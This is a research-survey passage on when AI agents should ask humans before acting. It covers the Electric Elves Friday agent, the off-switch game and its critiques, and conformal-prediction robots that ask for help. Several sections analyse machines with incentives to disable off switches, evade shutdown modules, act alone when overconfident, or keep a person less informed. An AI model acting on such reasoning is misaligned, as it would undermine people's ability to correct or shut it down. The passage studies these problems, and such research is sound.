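The designers could still have introduced the same bias by mistake. If they had set the reward for a user's answer 30 too low, Friday would have behaved like an agent that overrated itself by 30. But anyone could have checked that number in the reward function, and Friday could not have changed it.

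A system that learns its behaviour from rewards does not have this guarantee. If its training penalizes questions too heavily, it may learn to keep control too often. There may then be no single number that shows an engineer how much the system gains from control, or whether it overrates itself. Learning does not have to produce a motive to keep control, though. The first version of Friday learned from examples of what its user wanted and gained nothing when the user let it act alone.

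### How sensitive Friday's behaviour was

The experiments in which Scerri and colleagues varied the weights in Friday's reward function also show how much its policy depended on the exact values. They varied one weight at a time, calculated a new policy for each value, and counted the states in which Friday would ask, delay the meeting, or announce whether the user would attend.

The first weight was the penalty for moving a meeting, set at 2 in the office, and the second was the penalty for making colleagues wait, set at 1. Small changes around either value made little difference to the policy. The third was the value of the meeting without the user, set at 0.25. The policy was much less stable when Scerri and colleagues varied this weight, because it affected both the value of important actions and the expected quality of Friday's own decisions. Small changes around 0.25 again made little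 difference, but elsewhere a small change could alter the policy sharply. They concluded that small errors in the model should not affect users much, but that other applications might be more sensitive.

Another experiment varied the user's response time and the cost of asking. At each cost, as response time increased, the number of states in which Friday asked stayed fairly flat, dropped sharply, and then levelled off. The paper attributes this drop to the difference between Friday's decision quality and the user's, which often fell within a narrow range, so rising wait costs overtook it in many states at about the same response time. If Friday had overrated itself, the drop would have come at a shorter response time. Near the drop, a small error in its self-assessment could have made it stop asking in many states at once.

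These results are reassuring about the settings used in the office, but they do not show whether Friday judged itself correctly. The second and third weights changed the estimated quality of its decisions only by changing how much good and bad outcomes counted. The researchers do not report varying the probabilities behind that estimate, such as the chance that a user who was away from the department would arrive 15 minutes late. A wrong probability of this kind would be the closest equivalent to the error b.

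They also counted states rather than losses, so a state that came up every day counted the same as one that never came up. Each new policy was the right one for the new weights. Measuring the harm from an error, as in the table above, would require calculating a policy from wrong values and then evaluating it with the correct ones.

The article suggests one protection against errors in the other inputs. In an example with exponentially rising wait costs, the expected utility of strategies with more transfers of control changed less as the response rate and wait cost varied. When wait costs were high and the user was unlikely to answer, *eDeA* lost much less utility than *e*. An agent that is unsure how quickly the user will answer therefore has a reason to prefer a longer strategy.

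### Rules that do not use the agent's confidence

Some users of Electric Elves wanted to make certain decisions themselves. Scerri and colleagues doubted that a typical user could use rewards and probabilities to describe how good their decisions were and how quickly they answered. Friday might have learned this from experience, but only after many interactions. The researchers therefore gave users a simple language for writing constraints, which could forbid or require particular states or actions.

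Some users kept Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime by forbidding every state with a meeting time of 12 PM. Others made Friday ask in certain situations by forbidding every other action. For example, a user who knew she always answered when she was in her office at meeting time could forbid Friday to decide alone then.

Friday had to choose a policy that had no chance of reaching a forbidden state or taking a forbidden action and was certain to reach every required state and take every required action. If the constraints ruled out every action in a state, that state also became forbidden, as did any earlier action that might lead to it.

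To find such a policy, the researchers changed value iteration so that each state had three values: whether a forbidden state or action might follow, which requirements the policy would satisfy, and its expected utility. The algorithm compared policies by these values in that order, so no gain in expected utility could justify violating a constraint. The researchers proved that the resulting policy obeys all the constraints whenever possible. If the constraints conflicted, Friday could detect this and tell the user.

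The researchers then combined all users' constraints, which came to ten distinct ones, and applied them to a version of the meeting process with 2,760 states. The constraints removed 1,180 of those states, or 43%, and cut the average number of available actions in the remaining states from 3.289 to 2.476. Only about the square root of the original number of possible policies remained, and calculating a policy took 28% less time. But no single user was able or willing to provide ten constraints, so each user's own constraints would have left Friday with more choices.

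A constraint works however highly the agent rates itself and whether or not it gains from keeping control. Suppose the user in the first example forbids the agent to decide alone during the first six minutes. An agent that overrates itself by 60 would otherwise decide at once, but now it must ask and wait. It takes control back after six minutes, as soon as the rule allows, and the expected utility rises from 40 to 65.1. An agent that placed an extra value of 60 on keeping control would do the same.

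But the agent still has to recognize when a constraint applies. Suppose the six-minute rule applies only when the user is at her workstation, and the agent wrongly believes she is there. She is actually out with a Palm and takes an hour on average to answer. Waiting six minutes then gives an expected utility of about 12, compared with 40.2 for the best wait. Friday depended on sensors and a clock for this kind of information. The guarantee of zero probability also depended on its model of what could happen next, so it did not cover changes that were impossible in the model.

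*Augmenting Markov Decision Processes with Advising* describes a later scheme based on a similar idea. The user can forbid actions in particular situations and mark states as desired, undesired or forbidden. This advice is meant to cover irregularities in the environment that the planning model leaves out, and it can apply to many plans without being repeated.

Constraints also rely on the user's judgement of herself. If a user forbids Friday to act alone because she is sure she will always answer, but then doesn't, Friday has to keep waiting while her colleagues sit in the meeting room.

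## The off-switch game: when a machine has reason to let a person decide

Users of Electric Elves could make Friday ask by forbidding it to act alone. The off-switch game models a machine that asks without such a rule, because asking serves its own goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the concern that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. The paper proposes giving the machine a different goal, which is to do what is best for a person, while leaving it uncertain about what that is. If the person then reaches for the switch, the machine learns that its plan was probably bad.

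### The three moves

The machine is considering one action, whose value to the person, U, may be positive or negative. The person knows U but cannot write it down for the machine, which has only a belief about U, meaning a probability distribution over its possible values. The machine moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell the person what it intends and wait for an answer. If it waits, the person either lets it act or switches it off.

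| The machine's move | Payoff if the person chooses "off" | Payoff if the person chooses "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Each cell has only one payoff because the machine's goal is the person's good. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) stresses that the game covers any situation in which an agent can defer a decision to a person, so the off switch need not be a physical button.

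Asking has value only if the person's answer depends on U. Suppose the machine expected her to switch it off with some fixed probability, whatever it was about to do. Asking would then be worth only a fraction of the expected value of acting, so it could never be better than both acting and doing nothing.

### A person who always chooses well

A rational person lets the machine act when U is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise. Asking therefore yields U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. Acting at once always yields U, and switching off always yields 0. Whatever U is, asking is at least as good as either alternative, which is the first part of Theorem 1. The second part is that asking is strictly better than both if the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

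Let Δ be the value of asking, meaning the expected payoff from asking minus that of the machine's next best move. Theorem 1 gives it as

Δ = min{ Pr(U > 0) E[U | U > 0], Pr(U < 0) E[−U | U < 0] }.

The left-hand quantity is the expected good from the cases in which the action helps, and the right-hand quantity is the expected harm from the cases in which it hurts. If the expected good is larger, the machine would have acted without asking, so asking avoids the harm. If the expected harm is larger, the machine would have switched itself off without asking, so asking gains the good. Δ is therefore the smaller of the two.

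Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. In a second version, the range is −10 to 90, so Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Rob still has a reason to ask, but asking adds only 0.5 instead of 8.

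Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers expected utility. Neth objects that the theorem, as I. J. Good proved it in 1967, holds only for agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case will sometimes refuse free information because it might be misleading. An agent that suspects it will update wrongly may also refuse, and any real machine has reason to suspect this because exact updating is computationally intractable.

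Neth's objection seems weaker against the original game than against more realistic versions in which the person's answer is only evidence that the machine must interpret before it decides for itself. In the original, the person's answer is final and always right, so asking gives at least as good a result as not asking for every possible U. Even an agent that cares mainly about the worst case should therefore ask.

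### A person who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows quite well what it should do, and the toddler would press a red button for no good reason, so the car shouldn't offer one. To study less extreme cases, they assume that the person lets the machine act with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

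where β measures how error-prone she is. With β = 1, she approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and blocks an action worth −3 about 95% of the time, so she errs mostly when little is at stake. As β approaches 0 she becomes fully rational, and as it grows she comes closer to tossing a coin.

If the machine's belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Theorem 2 gives the value of asking as

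Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

The terms have these meanings:

- σ² is the variance of the machine's belief, so it is larger when the machine is less sure what the action is worth.
- E[π′(U)] is the average rise in the person's chance of approving when U rises slightly. It is high when her decisions follow U closely and near zero when they are random or always the same.
- |μ| is the size of the machine's best estimate, which is also what the machine expects to lose if someone overrules that estimate at random.
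- Pr(C) is the probability of a correction, in which she overrules what the machine would otherwise have done. If μ is positive, a correction means switching it off. If μ is negative, it means letting it act.

The product |μ| Pr(C) is therefore what the expected loss would be if her interventions were unrelated to U, as lightning is. The first term is the gain from their being related to U. When the loss exceeds the gain, the machine acts alone if μ is positive and switches itself off if μ is negative. In the toddler's case, σ is small, β is large and μ is positive, so the car drives on without asking.

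Wängberg and colleagues argue that normal beliefs and this particular pattern of errors are often unnatural, and they replace both. The machine may have any belief, and the person chooses correctly with one probability when the action is good and another when it is bad. Their expected values show that asking beats acting at once when

(chance the action is bad) × (average harm) × (chance she blocks a bad action)

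is greater than

(chance the action is good) × (average benefit) × (chance she blocks a good action).

The machine should ask only if the person would prevent more harm than good. Suppose that 90% of actions are good and worth 10 on average, while the rest do harm of 50 on average, and that she blocks 80% of the bad actions and 5% of the good ones. She prevents an average of 4 in harm and 0.45 in good per case, so the machine should ask. But if the machine estimates that 99% of its actions are good, it calculates these values as 0.40 and 0.495, and so acts without asking. The trade-off in Theorem 2 therefore holds without the theorem's special assumptions, and the machine still needs an accurate estimate of its own reliability.

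The same problem arises even when the person never errs, if the machine might misunderstand her. Neth imagines a noisy channel through which Rob sometimes hears "yes" as "no" or the reverse. If this happens to 5% of Alice's answers, asking about the hotel that Rob is 90% sure she wants is worth about 38.5, less than the 40 from booking at once. Because Rob is already nearly sure, any error rate above about 1.2% is enough to make him book without asking. When his range was −40 to 60 and he was less sure, the error rate would have had to exceed 30%.

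### Where overconfidence matters

A numerical example can separate the cases in which overconfidence matters from those in which it doesn't. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from the published work. Suppose that the machine's belief is normal with a mean of 1 and that its standard deviation should be 2. The action then has a 31% chance of being bad. For a rational person and a positive mean, the formula in Theorem 1 becomes

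Δ = σ φ(μ/σ) − μ [1 − Φ(μ/σ)],

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. With σ = 2, this is 2 × 0.352 − 0.309, or about 0.40. Now suppose that the machine is overconfident and believes the standard deviation is 0.5. It then sees only a 2% chance that the action is bad and puts the value of asking at 0.004.

If asking has no drawback, this mistake doesn't change the outcome. The value of asking is still positive, so the machine still asks, and the person still blocks every bad action. Even a completely certain machine would have no reason to avoid asking, though it would have no reason to prefer it either. Overconfidence alone therefore doesn't reverse Theorem 1, but it removes nearly all of the incentive that could outweigh a drawback.

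Now suppose that asking the person lowers the payoff by 0.1. A machine with the correct belief still asks, and gains 0.30 on average after subtracting the 0.1. The overconfident machine expects asking to add only 0.004, so it doesn't ask and misses that 0.30. It would do the same with any believed standard deviation below about 1.07, which is roughly half the correct value.

An error-prone person can have the same effect even if asking is free. With β = 1, Theorem 2 gives these values:

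| | Machine with the right belief (σ = 2) | Overconfident machine (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from answers that depend on U | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Loss if the answers did not depend on U | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Value of asking | 0.21 | −0.23 |

The overconfident machine expects most of the person's objections to be mistakes, so it acts alone, even though asking the person would have raised the average payoff from 1.00 to 1.21.

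Underconfidence also causes losses when there is a penalty for asking. If the penalty is 0.5, the machine should act alone, because the answer is worth only 0.40. A machine that believes the standard deviation is 4 estimates that the answer is worth 1.15, so it asks and loses a net 0.10.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise conclude, in their Remark 2, that an agent that is overconfident about what its actions are worth will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In their supporting experiment, a designer programs a machine for customers she has never met. She knows from market research how U varies among customers, and the machine receives a noisy signal of each customer's U. She can keep the machine uncertain, and so strengthen its incentive to ask, by making it treat the signal as noisier than it is.

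That incentive kept growing as the machine's uncertainty increased. But the average value to customers peaked when the standard deviation of the machine's belief matched that of the true posterior, the belief that correct updating would have produced. Decision theory predicts this, because no agent can do better on average than one that maximises expected utility with the right probabilities. Extra uncertainty did more harm when the machine had more actions to choose from. A machine that has no information about what the customer wants can't tell which action to propose, even if it is willing to ask.

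*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) changes how the machine forms its belief. The person first sends the machine a set of her preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes she likes better. The machine uses them to estimate her utility, then implements a new option, keeps the old one or defers to her. She has bounded rationality, so she may pick the worse of two options when they are nearly equal to her.

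As in the earlier results, a machine that is uncertain always has reason to defer to a rational person, and a machine will defer to an error-prone person only if it is uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues also show that when there is a penalty for sending messages, a machine without uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person.

The researchers then ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine learned from 30 noisy preferences. A machine that kept only its best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three methods that kept a full distribution did defer, and they made similar decisions. They conclude that designers should avoid models that don't represent uncertainty.

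That is sound advice, but representing uncertainty is not enough. The machine in the example above also had a distribution, but it was too narrow. The simulations provide little evidence about that problem, because they drew the person's utility from the same general family of functions that the machine used as its starting assumption. Benavoli and colleagues doubt that machine and person would share such an assumption in practice.

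In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goals while helping her. Asking her before acting nearly always has some drawback. Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), where "corrigibility" means letting people correct or shut down a system, notes that a household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be practically useless, so the best machine sometimes acts on an uncertain guess. In a comment, Gleave says he would prefer a robot that asks only when it is truly uncertain, provided that its uncertainty is calibrated.

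The presence of other machines can also give a machine a reason not to wait for a person. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether machines that would each defer to a person when alone will still defer when other machines are present. If each expects a rival to act first, a machine that waits for a person may lose its advantage.

### The game and the office agents

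In both the off-switch game and the threshold rule, a machine should ask when the information it would gain is worth more than what is lost by asking. The threshold rule is a special case of the game. Suppose that an action is good with probability p and otherwise does harm L, that acting is better on average than doing nothing, and that the person is rational. By Theorem 1, the value of asking is then (1 − p)L. If asking lowers utility by k, the machine should therefore act alone when p is above 1 − k/L, as before.

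But the off-switch game and Friday differ in what the machine is unsure about. In the game, it is unsure what the person wants, and she is assumed to know. Friday was sometimes unsure about this too, for instance when it didn't know whether its user was willing to give a talk. In its most common decision, though, it was unsure about facts, such as whether the user would arrive on time, and about how good its own choice would be. The user might misjudge such facts too. An agent that is better informed about the facts than the person can therefore have a good reason to act alone, and the original game leaves this reason out.

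Confidence about facts is also easier to check, because anyone can compare Friday's predictions with when its user arrived. Nobody can observe U, so the main evidence about a machine's belief is how often the person says no. In the example with a mean of 1, a machine that believes the standard deviation is 0.5 expects her to block about 2% of its proposals, whereas a rational person would block 31%. A short record of her answers would reveal the error. But if asking lowers the payoff by 0.1, this machine never asks, so no such record exists.

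The off-switch game lasts one round and the person answers at once, so it has no equivalent of the waiting that shaped the office agents' strategies. Freedman and Gleave show that the number of rounds matters too. Suppose the game has 100 rounds, and the machine has one action worth −1 and another worth 1. It proposes the bad one, and the person tells it to shut down. If she is rational, the machine can conclude that this action is bad, but it does better for her by staying on and proposing the other. Freedman and Gleave restore the machine's incentive to obey by letting her say "wait" as well as "off", so that "off" means nothing else is worth trying.

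The largest assumption is that the machine maximises the person's utility and gains nothing else from acting, so it has no reason to misreport its confidence or avoid her answer. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), this solution works for the kind of agent that cares about respecting human preferences. Such an agent would not regard obeying a shutdown request and evading it as equally good, even if everything that followed were the same.

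Without this assumption, Theorem 1 doesn't apply. Suppose that the machine with the right belief, a mean of 1 and a deviation of 2, gains an extra 0.5 whenever it acts without asking. Acting is now worth 1.5 to it and asking 1.40, so it acts, even though its belief is correct, the person is rational and asking carries no penalty. Making the machine more uncertain could restore its incentive to ask, but its belief would then be wrong. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that gains from being trusted, like those in the Confidence Game, for the same reason.

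### When the machine knows things the person does not

In the original game, the person knows everything she needs to judge the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, so the machine and the person each see only part of the situation. The person is still rational, the two still share a payoff, and asking still carries no penalty, but the machine may do best by acting without asking.

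In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The machine has some code that works only on the old version or only on the new one, again with equal probability, and only the machine knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
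|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. She should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff from running the code is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2. The average over all four cases is then 1. If the machine instead runs old-version code at once and asks only about new-version code, her answers stay the same and the average rises to 7/4. The machine now sometimes runs code that she would have stopped had she known everything. This is worthwhile because the loss of 1 is small compared with the gain of 3 when the code works.

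This is possible partly because the request itself gives the person information. If she knows the machine's policy, she can infer from being asked that the code is for the new version. The choice to ask works like a report, and she relies on the machine to make that choice correctly.

Garber and colleagues show that the original result still holds when the person knows everything the machine knows, even if neither knows the whole situation. The machine can then always defer without loss. If instead the machine knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. When each knows something the other doesn't, changes that look helpful can make the machine defer less often. In one variant of the file example, telling the person the full version number instead of only its first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but makes the machine ask about one kind of code instead of both.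 In other examples, the machine asks less often after it loses information, or after it gains the ability to send a more detailed message.

However, if the machine can tell the person everything it has seen, at least one best policy is for it to always defer. In the file example, one word about the code would be enough for her to run it only when it matched her computer, and the average would be 2.

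This result requires the machine to report accurately. If it misidentifies the code in 20% of cases and the person believes it every time, the average falls from 2 to 1.3. At a 30% error rate, the average is 0.95, below the 1 she would get without any report. If she knew about the 30% error rate, she would run the code on version 2.0 whatever the machine told her, and would average 1.15. Knowing how reliable the reports are therefore protects her, and she loses that protection if the machine overstates its reliability.

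In Garber and colleagues' game, the machine also has no reason to lie to the person, but only because they share a payoff, so any harm to her is equally a loss to the machine. Benavoli and colleagues prove a related result about messages from the person to the machine. Someone who knows her own preferences well enough to report them honestly has no reason to mislead a machine that serves her. Their proof does not cover whether the machine would be honest with her.

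Assuming that the person understands why the machine is asking is also a strong assumption. Garber and colleagues consider a person who ignores the machine's reason for asking and judges each request only by what she has seen herself. Giving her more information can then lower the average payoff, so a machine that chose what to show her might have a reason to keep her less informed, even though its goal is to do what is best for her.

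*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) treats deference and truthfulness as goals in their own right. It ranks them, along with keeping the off switch available and avoiding large side effects, above success at the task, so that no gain on the task can justify sacrificing them. The paper claims to prove that such an agent defers correctly in one round of Garber and colleagues' game. The agent's honesty therefore no longer depends on its estimate of what would benefit the person, although engineers must still get it to learn truthfulness accurately enough.

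### When the machine's model is wrong

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) objects that a machine built to serve a person may contain a programming error. In its example, the machine can take a safe action worth 1 to the person, or a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows what the risky action is worth and tells the machine what to do. In 10% of cases, however, a sign error in the code makes the machine value the risky action at 2 or 54 instead of 2 or −50. Both values are higher than 1, so the machine chooses the risky action whatever the person tells it.

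The sign error and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, and each time the person loses 50. That contributes −2.5 to her average, while the most she can gain is 2, so she would be better off without the machine. A chance to order a shutdown before the harm occurs doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey.

Theorem 1 fails here, even though it seemed to hold for any belief, because Carey's machine hears the person's instruction and then decides whether to follow it. In the original game, the person's answer is final once the machine has asked. Carey's machine will follow the instruction only if the instruction can change its estimate of what is best, which requires a model in which the truth is possible. Carey points out that the theorems assume the machine has the right belief after hearing from the person, and that a wrong starting belief could cause the same failure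 as a wrong sign.

A model that excludes the truth is a more serious kind of overconfidence than a standard deviation that is too small. With too small a standard deviation, the machine would still learn from enough refusals, but if its model excludes the truth, it may learn nothing useful however many refusals it receives.

Gleave links this to what Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that has learned all it can about a person's preferences has no uncertainty left, and so no reason to ask her. That may be acceptable if it has learned them correctly. But if it is wrongly certain that she loves vanilla ice cream, it may dismiss her request for chocolate as a failure to admit her real tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related limit of their model, in which the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about U.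 If the machine had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide alone.

Carey instead proposes a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could check rigorously and that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. In his example, the machine's response to the shutdown order is hard-coded. The person tells it to take the safe action and then to shut down. A working machine takes the safe action, which is worth 1 to her, while a faulty one ignores the first order but has to obey the second, which is worth 0. On average, she gets 0.9. Like the constraints that users placed on Friday, the module works regardless of how confident the machine is.

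It stops working if the machine can avoid situations where it would receive the order, because the faulty machine then does so and the loss of 50 comes back. Carey considers rewarding the machine for shutting down. A large reward makes it shut down even when working properly. A reward equal to what it would otherwise have earned works if avoiding the order would leave the machine worse off, but fails if it would leave the machine even slightly better off.

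Gleave replies that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, and that the inventors of the framework never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. This is a fair defence of the theorem but a weaker defence of relying on it for safety, since people most need an off switch when something else in the system has gone wrong. Carey thinks it is feasible to design a value-learning machine with no incentive to remove or evade its shutdown module, but his paper does not construct one.

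## Robots that ask for help at a threshold set from test data

The designers of Electric Elves had to estimate how good Friday's decisions were, and if they estimated badly, the agent asked at the wrong times. Another approach is to accept the agent's confidence as it is and use test cases to find the threshold that gives the failure rate the user wants. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language.

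Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model reads a description of the scene and writes four possible next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", labels the five with letters, and has the model choose a letter. The probability the model gives each letter is its confidence in that option. If only one option is plausible, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the plausible options to a person, who picks one or stops the robot if none is right.

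Ren and colleagues scored letters rather than whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length. When they scored whole sentences, the robot asked for help in every case of one simulated task, compared with 79% of cases with letters.

### Finding the threshold

KnowNo decides which options are plausible by conformal prediction, a statistical method that works as follows:

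1. Collect calibration cases like those the robot will meet, and label each with the right answer. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.
2. Give each case a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate ε. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
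4. In each new case, keep every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q.
5. Act if exactly one option is left, and ask otherwise.

Suppose there are nine calibration cases and the user accepts a failure rate of 20%. The model's confidence in the right answer was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10, so the scores, which are one minus the confidence, run from 0.05 to 0.90. The threshold is the eighth-smallest score, since 10 × 0.8 = 8. That score is 0.70, so the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks for help. With 0.75 and 0.15, it keeps only the plastic bowl and acts.

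The method works because a new case from the same source as the nine old ones is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all the scores are ranked. Its score therefore has an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth-smallest old score, and whenever that happens, the right answer is among the options the robot keeps. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate.

### What the guarantee covers

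Conformal prediction guarantees coverage, meaning that the remaining options include the right one in at least a fraction 1 − ε of new cases. If the person always picks the right option when it is there, and the robot can carry it out, the robot completes at least that fraction of its tasks.

This guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, so coverage with a particular set may fall below the target. With nine calibration cases and a target of 80%, there is about a 12% chance that true coverage is below 65%. Ren and colleagues guard against this by making the threshold stricter, so that they can be 99% sure of reaching the target with the calibration set they have. With 400 cases and a target failure rate of 15%, they calibrate for a rate of about 11%.

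An invented, overconfident model always gives its top option a probability of 0.90, but that option is right in only six of the nine calibration cases. In the other three, the model gives the right answer probabilities of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The eighth-smallest score is now 0.98, so the threshold falls to 0.02. The other four options share the remaining 0.10, so at least one of them always passes the threshold along with the top option, and the robot asks for help every time. Without calibration, at a fixed threshold of 0.80, the robot would have acted every time and been wrong in a third of cases.

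Some faults in the model's confidence don't lead to extra requests for help. If every confidence value were 0.10 too high, the calibrated threshold would also be 0.10 higher, and the robot would ask in the same cases. The same is true of any distortion that preserves the order of the values. Conformal prediction can therefore make up for poor calibration, but when discrimination is poor, it can reach the target only by asking more often.

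Ren and colleagues replaced their usual language model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E whatever options they stood for. In kitchen cases, the robot still chose the right plan 87% of the time, above its target of 85%, but it asked for help 86% of the time, compared with 67% with PaLM-2L.

### The robot experiments

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls on a table, following vague instructions. With a target of 85%, it asked for help in 18% of cases where an object had an unusual name, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. It asked in 69% of cases where the position was vague ("next to") and 79% where the number was vague ("a few blocks").

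Ren and colleagues then tested real robots. One sorted toy food onto two plates according to a person's tastes, which its instructions only partly described. Another moved around an office kitchen, fetching things, putting them in drawers or throwing them away. They compared KnowNo with a method called Simple Set, which adds options, most likely first, until their combined confidence reaches a chosen level. They set that level so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

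| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of cases |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of cases |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | Never |

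KnowNo reached its targets for choosing plans and asked for help less often than Simple Set. In the sorting task, it still needed help at least once in 92% of trials, so a person would have had to stay nearby almost all the time. But many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, and a robot given clearer ones would ask less.

The robot can also meet the target while often being wrong when it acts alone. In the kitchen, it acted without help in 33% of cases and had the wrong plan in 13% of all cases. If it had acted alone every time its plan was wrong, it would have been wrong in 39% of the cases it handled alone. The actual figure may be much lower, but the guarantee doesn't rule out 39%, because it averages over the cases in which the robot asks and those in which it acts alone. The guarantee also counts every failure equally. KnowNo uses the same threshold for putting a bowl in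 the microwave as for putting a drink in a drawer, although the threshold rule would require more confidence for the bowl, because a metal one could start a fire.

A designer can instead set a target error rate for the decisions the agent makes alone. Liu and Du (2026) did this in *LoMASA* for a simulated sales assistant that decides whether to commit to a price quote. They used a separate set of validation cases to choose the lowest threshold at which no more than 10% of the decisions above it were wrong. On new cases, 10.6% of the 574 commitment decisions the assistant made alone were wrong. This is close to the target, but the method can't guarantee the error rate because it doesn't allow for a validation set that is unrepresentative by chance.

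### When the robot cannot do what it planned

In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan in 87% of cases but completed the task in 76%, mainly because it sometimes dropped things or otherwise failed to carry out its plan. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot always carries out its plan successfully.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. The robot generates several possible movements, predicts the result of each, and describes the results in words. A model that handles both images and text then judges which results match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option. Conformal prediction again decides which options to keep. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over the movement, and learns from the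 correction. The distinction between the two requests matters because answering a question takes much less effort than guiding a robot arm, but no answer would help a robot that lacks the skill.

### Tasks with many steps

A robot that chooses correctly 95% of the time at each of ten steps will complete only about 60% of its tasks if its errors are independent, and more if they tend to occur together. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that accurate confidence at each step therefore doesn't give accurate confidence in the whole task. If two steps each succeed 80% of the time, the chance that both succeed can be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

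KnowNo avoids this problem by calibrating on whole tasks. It scores each calibration task by the model's confidence in the right answer at the step where that confidence was lowest. A threshold low enough to keep the right answer at that step also keeps it at every other step, so the robot can apply the same threshold throughout without knowing what will come later. But the lowest confidence is usually lower in longer tasks, so the threshold falls and the robot asks for help more often at every step, including the easy ones.

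The calibration tasks must also be as long as the real ones. Lin and colleagues tested language-model agents on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents were overconfident late in the tasks, which the average over all steps did not show. A threshold set from short tasks could miss such errors.

Newer robots are harder to calibrate because their models turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, without a list of options to choose from. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) train a small predictor to estimate how far the robot's next movement is from what an expert would do. The robot asks for help when the estimate is above a threshold. Each request changes what happens next, so the researchers can't work out the effect of a threshold from recorded data. Instead, they rerun all the calibration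 tasks for each candidate threshold and count the failures.

A threshold passes if the robot fails so few test tasks that the result would be very unlikely if its true failure rate were the highest the user accepts. Suppose researchers test ten thresholds on 100 tasks, the user accepts a failure rate of up to 20%, and the researchers accept a 10% chance of passing at least one bad threshold. They divide that 10% equally among the thresholds, so each bad threshold can have at most a 1% chance of passing, which allows at most 10 failures. The robot then uses the passing threshold that leads to the fewest requests for help.

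In simulation, the robots reached their target success rate in 11 of 12 settings and missed it by 1.1 percentage points in the other. For one of the three models tested, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0% when the expert made 49% of the decisions. Asking equally often but at random raised it only to 65.5%, so the predictor found moments when help was useful. However, the targets were modest. On the longest tasks, the same model's target was 40%, and it reached 42.7% with the expert making two-thirds of the decisions. The expert was another trained program, so the experiment does not show how people would cope with so many requests.

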